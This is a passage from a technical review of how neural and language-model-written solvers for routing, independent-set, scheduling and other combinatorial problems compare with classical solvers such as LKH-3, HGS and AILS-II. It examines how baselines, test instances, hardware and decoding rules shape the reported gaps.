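Suppose the best known solution to one of the six largest instances has a total distance of 100. With the average gaps in the table, SIL's routes would measure 107.40, those of HGS 107.86 and those of AILS-II 101.58. SIL's routes would then be 0.4% shorter than those of HGS, a leading classical solver, but 5.7% longer than those of AILS-II. The three solvers had similar amounts of time, between about 70 minutes and two hours on average, so whether SIL appears better or worse than classical solvers depends on which one a paper uses as its baseline.

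Even SIL's win over HGS depends on which version is used. Luo and colleagues published five, trained on problems of different sizes, and their gaps on these six instances ranged from 7.40% to 11.46%. Only the version trained on 50,000-customer problems beat HGS. Ba and colleagues selected that version using results on the test instances, which a user with new instances could not do.

HGS is a weak baseline at this size. It leads nearest neighbour by about 21 percentage points on the small instances but by only 4 on the six largest. SIL could therefore beat HGS on 10,000 or more random customers, as claimed, and still lose clearly to the best classical solver. Luo and colleagues did not run AILS-II. If AILS-II beats HGS by a similar margin on random instances as on the library ones, it would also beat SIL, whose lead over HGS is 0.7% to 2.6%.

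On the 99 smaller instances, SIL did slightly worse than nearest neighbour. A likely reason is that all versions of SIL trained on long routes, with 50 to 400 customers each. When routes are short, much of the distance lies between the depot and the customers, so dividing customers among vehicles matters more than ordering a long chain of neighbouring stops. Route length varies a great deal across CVRPLIB instances, whose names usually give the number of nodes and the minimum number of routes. Among the new large instances presented in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (2026), XL-n2681-k540 has about 5 customers per route and XL-n2961-k55 has about 54.

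ReLD, Huang and colleagues' solver with a strengthened decoder, was the best of the greedy networks on these 99 instances. Its gap was fourteen times that of HGS, but it took less than half a second per instance, while HGS took almost two minutes to reach its best solution.

### How test conditions can flatter a network

Researchers often train a separate network for each problem size, and often present the results in one table as if they came from a single solver. Some of these networks work well only close to their training size. GenSCO had a gap of 0.03% on 1,000 random cities in the first protocol, where it could use a version trained for that size. When Davidovitch and colleagues ran a version trained on 1,000 cities on maps of 10,000, its gap was 25%. Networks trained on large maps can also do badly on small ones. Ba and colleagues tested five versions of Fast T2T on small library maps,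 and the gap was 10% for the version trained on 100 cities and 44% for the one trained on 10,000.

The running time reported for LKH-3 depends heavily on its settings. For one random map of 10,000 cities, Luo and colleagues list 33 minutes, and *EDISCO* (2026), which presents another diffusion solver, lists 248 seconds. By limiting LKH-3 to one trial, Davidovitch and colleagues solved 16 such maps in 5.6 minutes on one processor core, or 21 seconds each. These tours were 0.085% longer than reference tours from LKH-3 runs that took much more time. With 32 trials, each map took 29 seconds, and the tours were slightly shorter than the references.

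SIL took 17 minutes to produce tours with a gap of 1.8% on maps of this size. That is about half the time of a 33-minute LKH-3 run, with slightly longer tours, but a 21-second run produced shorter tours than SIL almost fifty times faster. The machines differed, but hardly enough to explain that difference in speed.

A similar problem affects a claimed tie on maps of 1,000 random cities. In *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers*, Basson and Preux (2026) found that their solver, PCI, matched LKH-3's trade-off between time and quality, with a best average gap of 0.31%. But they ran LKH-3 for at least 500 trials per map in every setting, whereas Davidovitch and colleagues measured a gap of 0.14% for LKH-3 after a single trial, at 0.2 seconds per map. The tie therefore probably depends on running LKH-3 much longer than necessary.

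On the CVRP, a widely copied way of running LKH-3 gives it a harder problem than the network has to solve. *A hybrid quantum-classical neural network for learning to route* (2026) explains that the scripts released by Kool and colleagues do not specify the number of vehicles, so LKH-3 uses the smallest number that could carry the total demand. If the demand is 490 and each vehicle carries 50, LKH-3 must find ten routes that are 98% full on average. The network is allowed to use an eleventh vehicle, which can shorten the total distance.

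Some papers use a baseline that is easier to beat. Liu and colleagues compared Scale-Net and its competitors with OR-Tools. On instances with 1,000 customers, some of whom return goods, all five networks beat OR-Tools by between 3% and 9%. Since every network won by this much, OR-Tools was probably far from the optimum. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, PyVRP, an open-source solver built on HGS. On the plain CVRP with 500 customers, POMO's routes were 20% longer than PyVRP's, and RouteFinder's were 12% longer.

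Papers can also reuse baseline results from earlier papers. *Beyond Static Priors* (2026), which combines a network with an ant-colony search, reports the same HGS route lengths and running times as Luo and colleagues, including a length of 267.73 in 8.1 hours for 50,000 customers. The identical running times suggest that nobody ran HGS again, so a baseline that was weak for large instances in 2025 was still used for comparison in 2026.

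The choice of library instances also affects the results. For their two smaller CVRPLIB groups, Davidovitch and colleagues kept only instances with 7 to 14 customers per route, close to the 10 in their training data, and their solver, ResizeCO, had gaps of 3.7% and 3.8%. They did not apply this filter to the group with 7,000 to 15,000 customers, where routes had 21 to 100 customers and the gap was 8.6%. These instances are also larger, so route length may explain only part of the increase. Ba and colleagues use a broader test set, but it is skewed too, with circuit layouts making up 43% of the TSP maps and small instances 90% of the CVRP maps. Results by size group are therefore more informative than overall averages.

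Differences in hardware make speeds hard to compare. ResizeCO solved 16 random maps of 10,000 cities in 34 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, with a gap of 2.05%, while LKH-3 took 5.6 minutes for the same set on one processor core. Because the maps are independent, LKH-3 could solve them in parallel on 16 cores in a little over 20 seconds, and its tours would still be better. For a single urgent map, ResizeCO is faster, at about 2 seconds against 21. Davidovitch and colleagues plot quality against time for this size only up to five minutes, so LKH-3 does not appear on the chart.

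### The case for learning, and whether the greedy rule is fair

Ba and colleagues describe their view of learned solvers as cautiously optimistic and give several reasons. On random maps, most networks designed to generalise beat the hand-written rule of the same type. In both protocols, solvers such as L2R, ICAM and ReLD, which receive distances as an extra input, also beat nearest neighbour, so they must have learned something useful beyond distance. Ba and colleagues attribute the weak library results mainly to training on a narrow range of maps. They add that learned improvement methods put their networks inside simpler search procedures than the best classical solvers use, and that a little extra training on a company's own instances might close part of the gap.

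L2R does much better than nearest neighbour on the TSP, with a gap of 8% against 26%, but only slightly better on the six largest CVRP instances, with 11.1% against 11.8%. Narrow training is a plausible cause of L2R's remaining gaps, but the survey by Ba and colleagues did not test this, since it did not retrain any network. On the 50 largest TSP library maps, SIL with rebuilding had a gap of 7.3% when trained on maps of 1,000 cities and 4.6% when trained on maps of 100,000. Larger training maps therefore helped on large library maps, but every version of SIL in this comparison trained on uniformly random points, so the effect of more varied training maps remains unknown.

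One objection to the second protocol is that it puts the networks at a disadvantage, since LKH-3 and HGS run their full search while a construction network gets one greedy attempt. Ba and colleagues defend the rule as a way to measure what a network has learned, without credit for search procedures added around it. How much the rule matters depends on the type of solver.

It does not affect DRHG or SIL with rebuilding, because both could use their full 1,000 rounds. These two are also the best learned solvers on the TSP set, so greedy decoding does not explain the gap between them and LKH-3.

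The extra search that the rule forbids seems to help construction networks only modestly. Luo and colleagues ran BQ on TSPLIB maps with 1,000 to 5,000 cities, and a beam search with 16 partial tours reduced its gap from 11.6% to 10.6%. Davidovitch and colleagues ran ReLD on eight flipped and rotated copies of each map in two groups of CVRPLIB instances with fewer than 1,000 customers. Its gaps were 3.8% and 4.3%, close to the 4.1% that Ba and colleagues measured with greedy decoding on a wider selection. Neither change would bring these networks near the classical solvers.

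Diffusion solvers lose much more, because they normally rely on local search. Under the greedy rule, Fast T2T solved only 45 of the 228 TSP maps, with a gap of 10.5%. PCI uses the same published networks but turns each prediction into a valid tour, applies 2-opt, adds noise again and repeats. With eight parallel samples, Basson and Preux reached an average gap of 0.83% on 76 TSPLIB maps with 100 to 10,000 cities. They also used a graphics card with more memory than Ba and colleagues had, which may explain some of the additional maps solved. The second protocol badly underestimates what a user could achieve with this kind of solver.

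Much of that improvement, however, comes from hand-written rules such as local search. GFACS, which uses a network's scores to guide an ant-colony search, had a gap of 0.7% on small TSP maps in its original form, with local search. When Ba and colleagues switched off local search in the last round and took the best tour from that round, the gap rose to 32%. On small CVRP instances, it rose from 2.6% to 37%. The greedy rule is therefore reasonable for judging what a network has learned but too strict for judging a complete solver.

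Relaxing it would still leave LKH-3 ahead on library maps. Basson and Preux found PCI about one percentage point behind LKH-3 on TSPLIB for the same running time, even though their LKH-3 settings were slow. They attribute this to LKH-3's ability to exploit the structure of real maps, which a network trained on uniform points lacks. The one exception they found was the instance fl3795, on which PCI consistently beat LKH-3.

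### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer solvers have changed the ranking among learned methods on random TSP maps. *EDISCO* cites a gap of 1.53% in 52 seconds for the NEXCO solver on 10,000 cities, compared with DRHG's 1.80% in the first protocol. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports the smallest gaps of any learned solver in its comparison on 500 and 1,000 random cities. On 500 cities, its solver used less than a twentieth of the computation of LEHD with rebuilding. None of these solvers beats LKH-3, which had a gap of less than 0.1% on 10,000 cities in 21-second runs.

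The newest learned solvers have an advantage on the CVRP when time is very short. *JAMPR+/L2D* (2026) reports that its network beats HGS during the first seconds of a run on CVRPLIB instances with 200 to 1,000 customers. This is compatible with HGS's gap of 0.29% in the survey, because HGS took an average of 111 seconds to reach its best solutions there. The early advantage matters much more to a dispatcher who needs a new plan immediately than to one who plans overnight.

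ResizeCO provides the strongest evidence for learned solvers. On 128 random instances with 10,000 customers each, it took about 23 seconds per instance on a graphics card, and its routes were 0.1% shorter than those HGS found in four hours on one processor core. When HGS had about a minute, its routes were 0.8% longer than in the four-hour runs. Unlike in the TSP comparison, extra processor cores would not reverse the result, because with three cores HGS would get through the set at about ResizeCO's pace but its routes would still be about 1% longer than ResizeCO's. Routes averaged about 10 customers, so the result does not depend on very long routes like those in SIL's tests.

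Davidovitch and colleagues did not test AILS-II. On the six largest library instances in the survey, AILS-II's routes were about 6% shorter than those of HGS, a far larger lead than ResizeCO's. But AILS-II took an hour and a half on average to find them, and nobody has reported how good its routes are after 23 seconds.

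## Beyond routing: a benchmark of eight problems

In routing, a network can get most of what it needs from the coordinates of nearby customers, but many other combinatorial problems have no coordinates. *FrontierCO*, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, covers eight problems under one set of rules, so it helps show whether the weaknesses of learned solvers on maps from benchmark libraries are specific to routing.

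### The problems and the rules

Several of the problems concern graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some pairs of them.

| Problem | Task | Classical solver | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | Find the shortest closed tour through all cities | LKH-3 | 19 maps, 10,000 to 10 million cities |
| CVRP | Find the shortest routes that respect vehicle capacity | HGS | 10 instances, 3,000 to 30,000 customers |
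| Maximum independent set | Choose as many nodes as possible with no link between any two | KaMIS | 16 graphs, 1,150 to 4,000 nodes |
| Minimum dominating set | Choose as few nodes as possible so that every other node has a link to a chosen one | Gurobi | 20 graphs, 1.1 to 4.3 million nodes |
| Capacitated facility location | Decide which facilities to open and whom each serves, at least cost | Gurobi | 30 instances, 2,000 facilities and 2,000 customers |
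| Capacitated p-median | Open exactly *p* facilities and assign customers to them at least total distance | GB21-MH | 12 instances, 10,510 to 498,378 locations |
| Flexible job-shop scheduling | Assign the steps of each job to machines so that all work ends as early as possible | CPLEX | 20 instances, 10 to 100 jobs |
| Steiner tree | Connect a given set of nodes by the cheapest tree, using other nodes where they help | SCIP-Jack | 50 graphs, 64 to 4,096 nodes |

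The test instances come from competitions, public libraries and earlier papers. The easy sets contain 239 instances that were once challenging but that the best classical solvers now handle well. The 177 instances in the hard sets are open or take a lot of computation. Difficulty depends on more than size, since most of the hard Steiner instances have at most 4,096 nodes, yet SCIP-Jack does not solve them within an hour.

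By their own count, Feng and colleagues tested 16 machine-learning solvers for up to an hour per instance. All benchmark results below are primal gaps, with failed runs counted as 100%. The formula uses the absolute difference from the reference, so a solution better than the reference would also get a positive gap. For dominating sets and the hard facility-location instances, the references come from two-hour Gurobi runs, so Gurobi's tiny gaps there partly reflect a comparison with itself.

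Feng and colleagues ran two transformers, LEHD and SIL, on the two routing problems. Most of the other neural solvers they tested are graph networks, in which each node updates its vector using messages from the nodes linked to it instead of attending to all nodes. The results outside routing are therefore evidence about learned solvers in general and only indirectly about transformers.

The benchmark paper gives a range of 1,404 to 7,995,464 nodes for the easy independent-set graphs, but these figures seem to be twice the number of links. The graphs are complements of older test graphs, so they link the pairs that the originals leave unlinked. IRIDIA's *DIMACS benchmark set* lists the original called C4000.5 with 4,000 nodes and 4,000,268 links, so its complement has 3,997,732 links, and twice that is 7,995,464. The lower figure is twice the number of links in the complement of a graph with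 378 nodes. The independent-set results therefore cover graphs with up to a few thousand nodes, not millions.

### Results by problem

The table gives the average gap of the classical solver, the best neural solver and the best program written by a language model. Neural solvers here include networks that guide a classical solver.

| Problem | Classical, easy | Neural, easy | Language model, easy | Classical, hard | Neural, hard | Language model, hard |
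|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 0.03% | 2.51% | 5.65% | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| CVRP | 0.11% | 1.97% | 3.86% | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Independent set | 1.51% | 6.29% | 1.30% | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Dominating set | 0.00% | 66.21% | 6.19% | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| Facility location | 0.00% | 3.22% | 7.31% | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| p-median | 0.53% | 42.91% | 2.84% | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
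| Job-shop scheduling | 0.00% | 12.78% | 5.05% | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Steiner tree | 0.00% | 14.00% | 8.29% | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

No neural solver beat the classical one on any of the 16 sets, even though the table shows the best neural solver for each set, chosen after the results were known. The language-model programs won on two sets and beat the best neural solver on 11.

The networks did worst on dominating sets. A gap of 66% corresponds to a set about three times as large as the best known one, and on the hard graphs both networks ran out of memory. The best neural result was on hard scheduling, where L-RHO, a method that uses a network's predictions to simplify a sequence of smaller scheduling problems, came within 1.03% of the reference. It typically took 58 seconds, while CPLEX used the full hour. On the easy scheduling set, however, L-RHO's gap was 27%. A smaller gap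 on the harder set is possible because an instance can be very hard to solve exactly and still have many decent solutions.

### How LEHD got from 0.72% to 77%

LEHD's best-known result is a 0.72% gap on 1,000 random cities after 1,000 rounds of rebuilding. Luo and colleagues themselves measured a 4.1% gap on 22 TSPLIB maps with more than 1,000 cities. In *FrontierCO*, the gap was 10.2% on the 29 easy maps, which have up to 18,512 cities, and 76.8% on the hard set.

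Feng and colleagues blame most of this on earlier studies that trained and tested networks on random maps of the same size. That explanation does not quite fit LEHD, which trained on maps of 100 cities and already had to generalise to 1,000. Running time is another likely cause. In a separate test, LEHD took between 20 and 79 minutes to build a single greedy tour on each of the five maps with more than 11,000 cities, so a one-hour limit leaves little time for rebuilding.

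Failures account for most of the 77%. The published mean and standard deviation both fit 13 failures among the 19 hard maps. Counted at 100% each, those failures alone contribute:

13/19 × 100% = 68.4%

The remaining 8.4 points come from the other six maps, where the average gap would be:

8.4% × 19/6 ≈ 27%

The same calculation for DIFUSCO, the diffusion solver, also points to 13 failures. Its average gap on the hard set was 69%, but on the six maps it solved the gap would be about 2%. An average of 69% or 77% therefore mainly reflects how often the solver failed. This is still a fair result for someone who needs a tour of a million cities, but it does not mean that LEHD's tours were typically that bad.

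SIL's 21% probably understates what that solver can do. Feng and colleagues used the version trained on 1,000 cities, but versions trained on up to 100,000 do better on large library maps. LKH-3 also had room for improvement, since it typically stopped after 21 seconds on the hard maps.

Feng and colleagues also compared fast settings on 11 TSPLIB maps. LKH-3 took at most 5 seconds per map, with gaps of 0.1% to 2.3%. On a map of 13,509 American towns, its gap was 1.5% after 4 seconds. SIL, limited to ten rounds of rebuilding, had a gap of 11% after 42 seconds. DIFUSCO had a gap of 33% after just under three minutes, and LEHD had one of 42% after half an hour.

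### What the network adds to the rules around it

Many neural solvers contain substantial classical code, so Feng and colleagues removed the network from two of them and tested the remaining code. On the easy TSP set, DIFUSCO had a gap of 4.19%. The 2-opt procedure it uses to repair its tours had a gap of 20.09% on its own, and LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03%.

The second solver is GCNN, a graph network inside the open-source exact solver SCIP. The network chooses where branch and bound splits the problem, and it learned by imitating a slow rule that tests each candidate split before choosing one. On easy facility-location instances, the gap was 6.50% for SCIP alone, 3.22% for SCIP with the network, and 0.00% for Gurobi.

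Both networks clearly helped, but both started from weak methods. The 2-opt baseline was especially weak, with tours about 25% longer than the reference. In the 2026 survey by Ba and colleagues, random insertion, which has no improvement step, was about 15% above the reference on library maps. Feng and colleagues leave open whether a network would help a strong heuristic as much.

On the hard facility-location set, three learned branching rules all had the same gap, 55.35%, and the same standard deviation. This is most likely because SCIP did little or no branching within the hour on instances this large, so the choice of rule made no difference.

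### Steiner trees in the plane and elsewhere

Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Connecting them along three sides takes a total length of 3. If the graph also has a node in the centre, connecting every corner to it takes only 2.83. Such extra nodes are called Steiner points, and choosing them is the hard part of the problem.

Feng and colleagues trained one graph network to predict Steiner points on graphs drawn in the plane and another to do so on graphs that do not fit in the plane. SCIP-Jack supplied the answers. They scored the networks by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of predicted points that are right) and recall *R* (the share of right points that the network finds):

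F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The first network soon reached a high score. The second made no progress during training.

The graphs outside the plane were hypercubes, in which each node is a string of zeros and ones and links join strings that differ in one digit. All nodes have the same number of neighbours, so a node's surroundings are weak evidence of whether the best tree passes through it, whereas the positions of nearby towns in the plane are strong evidence. Feng and colleagues conclude that current networks rely on local structure and cannot really capture global structure.

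The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The two training sets differed in graph size as well as geometry. The 100 hypercubes had at most 1,024 nodes, while the planar set included ten graphs with 25,000 nodes each. A hypercube may also have many different trees of almost equal cost, which would make SCIP-Jack's choice among them partly arbitrary and hard for any network to predict. And a network that fails to learn a pattern from 100 examples might still be able to represent it.

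Good predictions in training did not lead to good trees either. On the easy set, made from real geographic data, the networks' gap was 14%, while SCIP-Jack matched the reference solutions, typically in 22 seconds. The networks trained by supervised learning and those trained by reinforcement learning had identical gaps and running times on both sets. This suggests that the results depended largely on the classical algorithm that turned their predictions into trees.

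Results on asymmetric TSPs, in which the distance from *i* to *j* may differ from the distance back, give some further support to the idea that geometry matters. Feng and colleagues collected such problems from areas such as crane operation, robot motion and data compression. RRNCO, a neural solver designed for asymmetric distances, had a gap of 15.5% on the harder instances, which have only 323 to 932 cities, while SIL had a gap of 2.5% on much larger maps in the plane. LKH-3 had a gap of 0.08% on the asymmetric instances, but took far longer on them than on planar maps of similar size.

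### The dispute over independent sets

The maximum independent set problem had already caused a public argument about weak baselines. In 2022 three researchers at Amazon, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, published a graph network that they described as matching or outperforming existing solvers on problems with millions of variables. The network gives each node *i* a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, and training minimises:

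−Σ pᵢ + P Σ pᵢpⱼ

The first sum rewards each chosen node, and the second penalises each link whose ends are both chosen. With P = 2, choosing both ends of an isolated link gives −2 + 2 = 0, while choosing one gives −1, so choosing one is better. The network needs no training set because it trains from scratch on each graph, much as active search can do in routing.

In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) compared the published results with a rule that takes a few lines of code. It picks the node with the fewest links, deletes that node and its neighbours, and repeats. On random graphs in which every node has five links, the rule found sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that any new method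 should at least beat this rule, but that doing so on such graphs would prove little. Simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, comes within about 1% of the estimated optimum on these graphs. They proposed testing on random graphs with more than 16 links per node, where large independent sets are probably much harder to find.

In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) argued that greedy rules do well on sparse random graphs in particular, that real networks are more structured, and that their critics had ignored their results on a different problem with denser graphs. They also improved the solver by replacing its graph convolutional network with a GraphSAGE network and raising P from 2 to 10. The improved solver matched the greedy rule on graphs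 with three links per node, but a small gap remained on graphs with five.

The reply shows that the original network was easy to improve, but not that it was competitive. On graphs with three links per node, the improved network reached about 94.7% of a theoretical upper bound on the size of the set, compared with 98.4% for simulated annealing. Schuetz and colleagues also reported that their network's running time grew more slowly than the greedy rule's, roughly as n^0.8 against n^1.15. But at those rates, even if the greedy rule were only 100 times faster at a million nodes, the network would match its speed only on a graph about 500,000 times larger.

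Neither version of this network is a transformer, and the critics tested only this one design, although their title is broader. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, extended the comparison to several newer methods and trained each network on the same kinds of graph it was tested on. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average of 100 links per node, KaMIS found sets averaging 66.6 nodes, compared with 63.9 for LwD, the best neural solver there, 60.6 for the greedy rule and 55.4 for DIFUSCO. The networks generally fell further behind on denser graphs, contrary to what the reply suggested. KaMIS also handled graphs with a million nodes on one processor thread, while the neural solvers exceeded the limits on memory or training time above 3,000 nodes.

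Wu and colleagues also examined how the solvers choose nodes. LTFT, a network that adds one node at a time, had largely learned the greedy rule of picking a node with the fewest remaining links. It did so in over 85% of its steps on most of the denser random graphs. For solvers that don't add nodes one by one, Wu and colleagues removed the chosen nodes from the finished set, always taking the one with the fewest links first, and checked how often the greedy rule could have made the same choice. The best solvers departed from the rule early on and followed it towards the end. DIFUSCO seldom followed it at any stage, and a local search afterwards improved its sets considerably, though not to the level of KaMIS.

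The original critics later helped to build harder tests. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) used graph colouring and satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. With three variables per clause, the better of two graph networks solved 92% of the solvable instances and a classical local search solved nearly all of them. With four, which is harder, they solved 67% and 95%. These instances had at most 256 variables, and the networks fell further behind on larger ones.

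Min and Gomes (2026) argue in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* that greedy rules are strongest where local choices determine a good solution, so a network that loses to one there may still be useful elsewhere. Their graph network outputs a whole tour in one pass, without any search, and beats nearest neighbour on random maps of up to 500 cities. They take this as evidence that it has learned non-local structure, but the evidence is weak because Karp's method shows that mostly local information is enough for good tours of large random maps.

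### Programs that language models wrote in 2025

Feng and colleagues also tested three methods in which a language model writes a solver that then runs without the model. Self-Refine has the model revise its best program so far. FunSearch and ReEvo keep a population of programs and prompt the model to write new ones based on them. All three used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, for 64 rounds. After each round, the new program ran for up to five minutes per instance on a small set of practice instances. The best program then got an hour on each test instance.

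ReEvo had the lowest average gap over all eight problems, 13.3%, followed by Self-Refine with 15.1% and FunSearch with 20.4%. Individual results varied far more. On hard dominating sets, Self-Refine's program had a gap of 5.7% and FunSearch's had a gap of 95%. On the hard TSP maps, even the best program's average gap was 32%, which corresponds to a tour 47% longer than the reference and is worse than nearest neighbour's result on random maps.

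Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned many heuristics but could not predict which would work. The practice instances probably made this worse because they were much smaller than the test instances. For the TSP, they had 1,000 cities, while the hard maps had up to 10 million. For p-median, they had 500 locations, while the largest test had almost 500,000. A program could do well on the practice instances and then run out of time or memory on the larger ones.

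The programs' two wins over classical solvers are narrow. On easy independent sets, Self-Refine's program had a gap of 1.30%, compared with 1.51% for KaMIS, but it ran for the full hour, while KaMIS typically stopped in less than four minutes. Self-Refine's program shrinks the graph by removing parts that are easy to decide, then solves small remainders exactly and searches large ones heuristically. On the hard CVRP set, FunSearch's program had a gap of 6.52%, compared with 6.74% for HGS. But HGS is a weak baseline for instances of this size, and AILS-II does much better on them.

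Most of the programs used simulated annealing or large neighbourhood search, and Feng and colleagues traced every algorithm to existing ones. These results are for a small model from 2025. In *FrontierOR* (2026), where newer models wrote optimisation programs, the best single attempts scored 39% against Gurobi on a combined measure of quality and time.

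## Experiments that isolate what the network, its size and its training data contribute

A benchmark result reflects the whole solver, which combines a network, its training instances and the search around it. To learn which of these accounts for the result, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. Feng and colleagues did this by removing the networks from two solvers, but the remaining code was weak. Other researchers have replaced the network with a formula, made it about 850 times larger, or retrained it on different instances.

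### Replacing the network with a formula

In 2024 Xia and colleagues took solvers in which a network's link scores guide a tree search, kept the search, and replaced the network with a formula called SoftDist, which uses only distances:

pᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/τ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between cities *i* and *j*, and τ is a single adjustable number. If a city has three possible neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and τ is 1, their scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula could outperform the trained networks it replaced, and LKH-3 outperformed the whole approach. Those networks therefore added little information beyond the distances. The test does not cover networks that build a tour city by city, which do not use tree search.

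Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Just Initialize*, removed training altogether. Their method builds a starting tour in three steps and then improves it by local search:

1. Join neighbouring cities into short paths of about 32 cities.
2. Treat each path as one unit and look for a short tour through the units.
3. Replace each unit with its cities, choosing where the tour enters and leaves.

On random maps of 100,000 cities, the finished tours were 3.65% longer than LKH-3's and took 12 seconds. The closest learned solver in the comparison, from Chen and colleagues, had a gap of 3.83% after 11.5 minutes. This ranking is less informative than the controlled tests, because some of the other learned solvers performed far worse than usual. SIL, for example, had a gap of 30% on 10,000 cities, while its greedy tours had a gap of 4% in the survey by Ba and colleagues.

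In one experiment with 100,000 cities, 2-opt finished 11.7% above the reference from its usual starting tour and 9.1% above it from the new one. Replacing 2-opt with a stronger search that includes Lin–Kernighan moves, while keeping the new starting tour, reduced the gap to 3.8%. The better start removed 2.6 percentage points, and the stronger search removed another 5.3.

The length of a starting tour was a poor predictor of its length after local search. Zhao and colleagues used three other rules to prepare tours almost exactly as long as their own, then ran the same 2-opt on all. Their own tours ended 9.1% above the reference, while the others ended 11.0% to 13.6% above it. Many papers judge a network by the length of its greedy tours, but this may therefore be a poor measure of how useful the network is for starting a search.

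The advantage over an ordinary greedy start was much smaller. On 100,000 cities, 2-opt ended with a gap of 7.66% when it began from the new start and 7.75% when it began from the greedy one, although the new start let it reach a gap of 10% with a third fewer move evaluations. The settings must have differed from those of the earlier test, in which the new start led to 9.1%. The new start requires no training, so it is a baseline that learned starting tours now have to beat, but Zhao and colleagues did not run a network's tours through the same search and so did not measure what learning would add.

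### A network with no search

Min and Gomes kept only the network. Their graph network assigns every city a position in the tour, and training directly minimises an approximate tour length. The network learns without solved examples, rewards or local improvement.

Let Tᵢₖ be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the network places city *i* at position *k*. The weight of the link from *i* to *j* is then:

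wᵢⱼ = Σₖ Tᵢₖ Tⱼ,ₖ₊₁

The position after the last one is the first. If city A has a weight of 0.9 at position 1 and city B has 0.8 at position 2, those two entries contribute 0.72 to the link from A to B. The training objective adds up all distances, multiplied by these weights:

Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼwᵢⱼ

When every Tᵢₖ is 0 or 1 and each position has exactly one city, this sum is the length of a real tour. The sum changes smoothly for values in between, so ordinary gradient training works. At run time, the Hungarian algorithm, a classical method for matching two sets one to one, gives each city its own position. Any such matching is a valid tour, so the output needs no repair step.

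Since the network beats nearest neighbour without any search, it must contain a working heuristic. But nearest neighbour is a weak baseline, and training took a lot of computation for such a modest target. Min and Gomes trained the 500-city version, which has 48 layers, on five million maps with 16 graphics processors. They can also run the network several times with random parts switched off and keep the shortest tour, which uses extra computation much as sampling does.

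### From one million to one billion parameters

Learned routing solvers are tiny compared with language models. POMO has 1.3 million parameters and LEHD has 3.1 million. In *LRM-1B*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four POMO-type networks, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. All four trained for 1.6 million steps on the same mixture of 16 vehicle-routing variants, with 50 to 200 customers and both uniform and clustered layouts. The largest used a different optimiser to save memory, so size was not the only difference.

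The table gives average gaps. The first two result columns cover all 16 variants and use HGS as the reference. The last two cover the plain CVRP on set X, a group of 100 CVRPLIB instances.

| Parameters | 100 customers, uniform | 300 customers, unfamiliar layouts | Set X, 100 to 300 customers | Set X, 700 to 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 4.38% | 7.88% | 6.31% | 15.25% |
| 5.0 million | 3.84% | 6.88% | 5.93% | 15.76% |
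| 38.9 million | 3.21% | 5.58% | 5.05% | 14.91% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.96% | 4.93% | 23.40% | 37.53% |

For the generated instances, Li and colleagues fitted a power law between the gap G and the number of parameters N:

G = (N/N₀)^(−0.066)

N₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.066), or 0.955, a reduction of about 5%. Halving the gap would take 2^(1/0.066), or roughly 36,000, times as many parameters, which is about 40 trillion when starting from the largest model.

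Even this may be optimistic, because the law is based on four models and the gain from the largest was smaller than predicted. Going from 38.9 million to 1.1 billion parameters should have reduced the gap by 20%, but it fell by 8% on uniform instances with 100 customers and by 12% on unfamiliar layouts with 300. A larger network may also need more training than a small one, and Li and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed.

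They fitted similar laws for computation at run time. Doubling the number of solutions built per instance reduced the gap by about 7% with 100 customers and by 4% with 200 customers in unfamiliar layouts. Since doubling the network's size reduced it by 5%, they concluded that increasing size helps more on harder instances. Their figures for total computation support the opposite conclusion. On the 200-customer instances, the largest network built ten solutions with 485 billion arithmetic operations and had a gap of 6.3%, while the 38.9-million-parameter network built 800 solutions with 436 billion operations and had a gap of 4.8%.

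The largest model still produces clearly worse solutions than classical solvers. On the plain CVRP, its solutions were 1.5% longer than those of HGS for 100 customers and 3.0% longer for 300. It was far faster, taking 0.05 and 0.46 seconds per instance, compared with 20 and 60 seconds for HGS.

It also did much better than earlier models for many variants, but size explains only part of the improvement. A 1.7-million-parameter version of RouteFinder had gaps of about 10% to 12% on most of the unfamiliar layouts with 300 customers. The smallest of the four new networks, which is no larger, averaged 7.9%. It had trained on many layouts and up to 200 customers, whereas RouteFinder had trained on at most 100. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came without any increase in size, probably in large part from broader training data.

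### Tight and loose vehicle capacity

On set X, the billion-parameter network did far worse than one about a thousandth its size. Li and colleagues attribute this to vehicle capacity. They describe each instance by the average demand of a customer divided by the capacity C:

R = (1/M) Σᵢ δᵢ/C

Here M is the number of customers and δᵢ is the demand of customer *i*. A full vehicle can serve about 1/R customers, so a high R means short routes. On set X, the largest network's gap rose sharply with R, while the 38.9-million-parameter network's gap did not.

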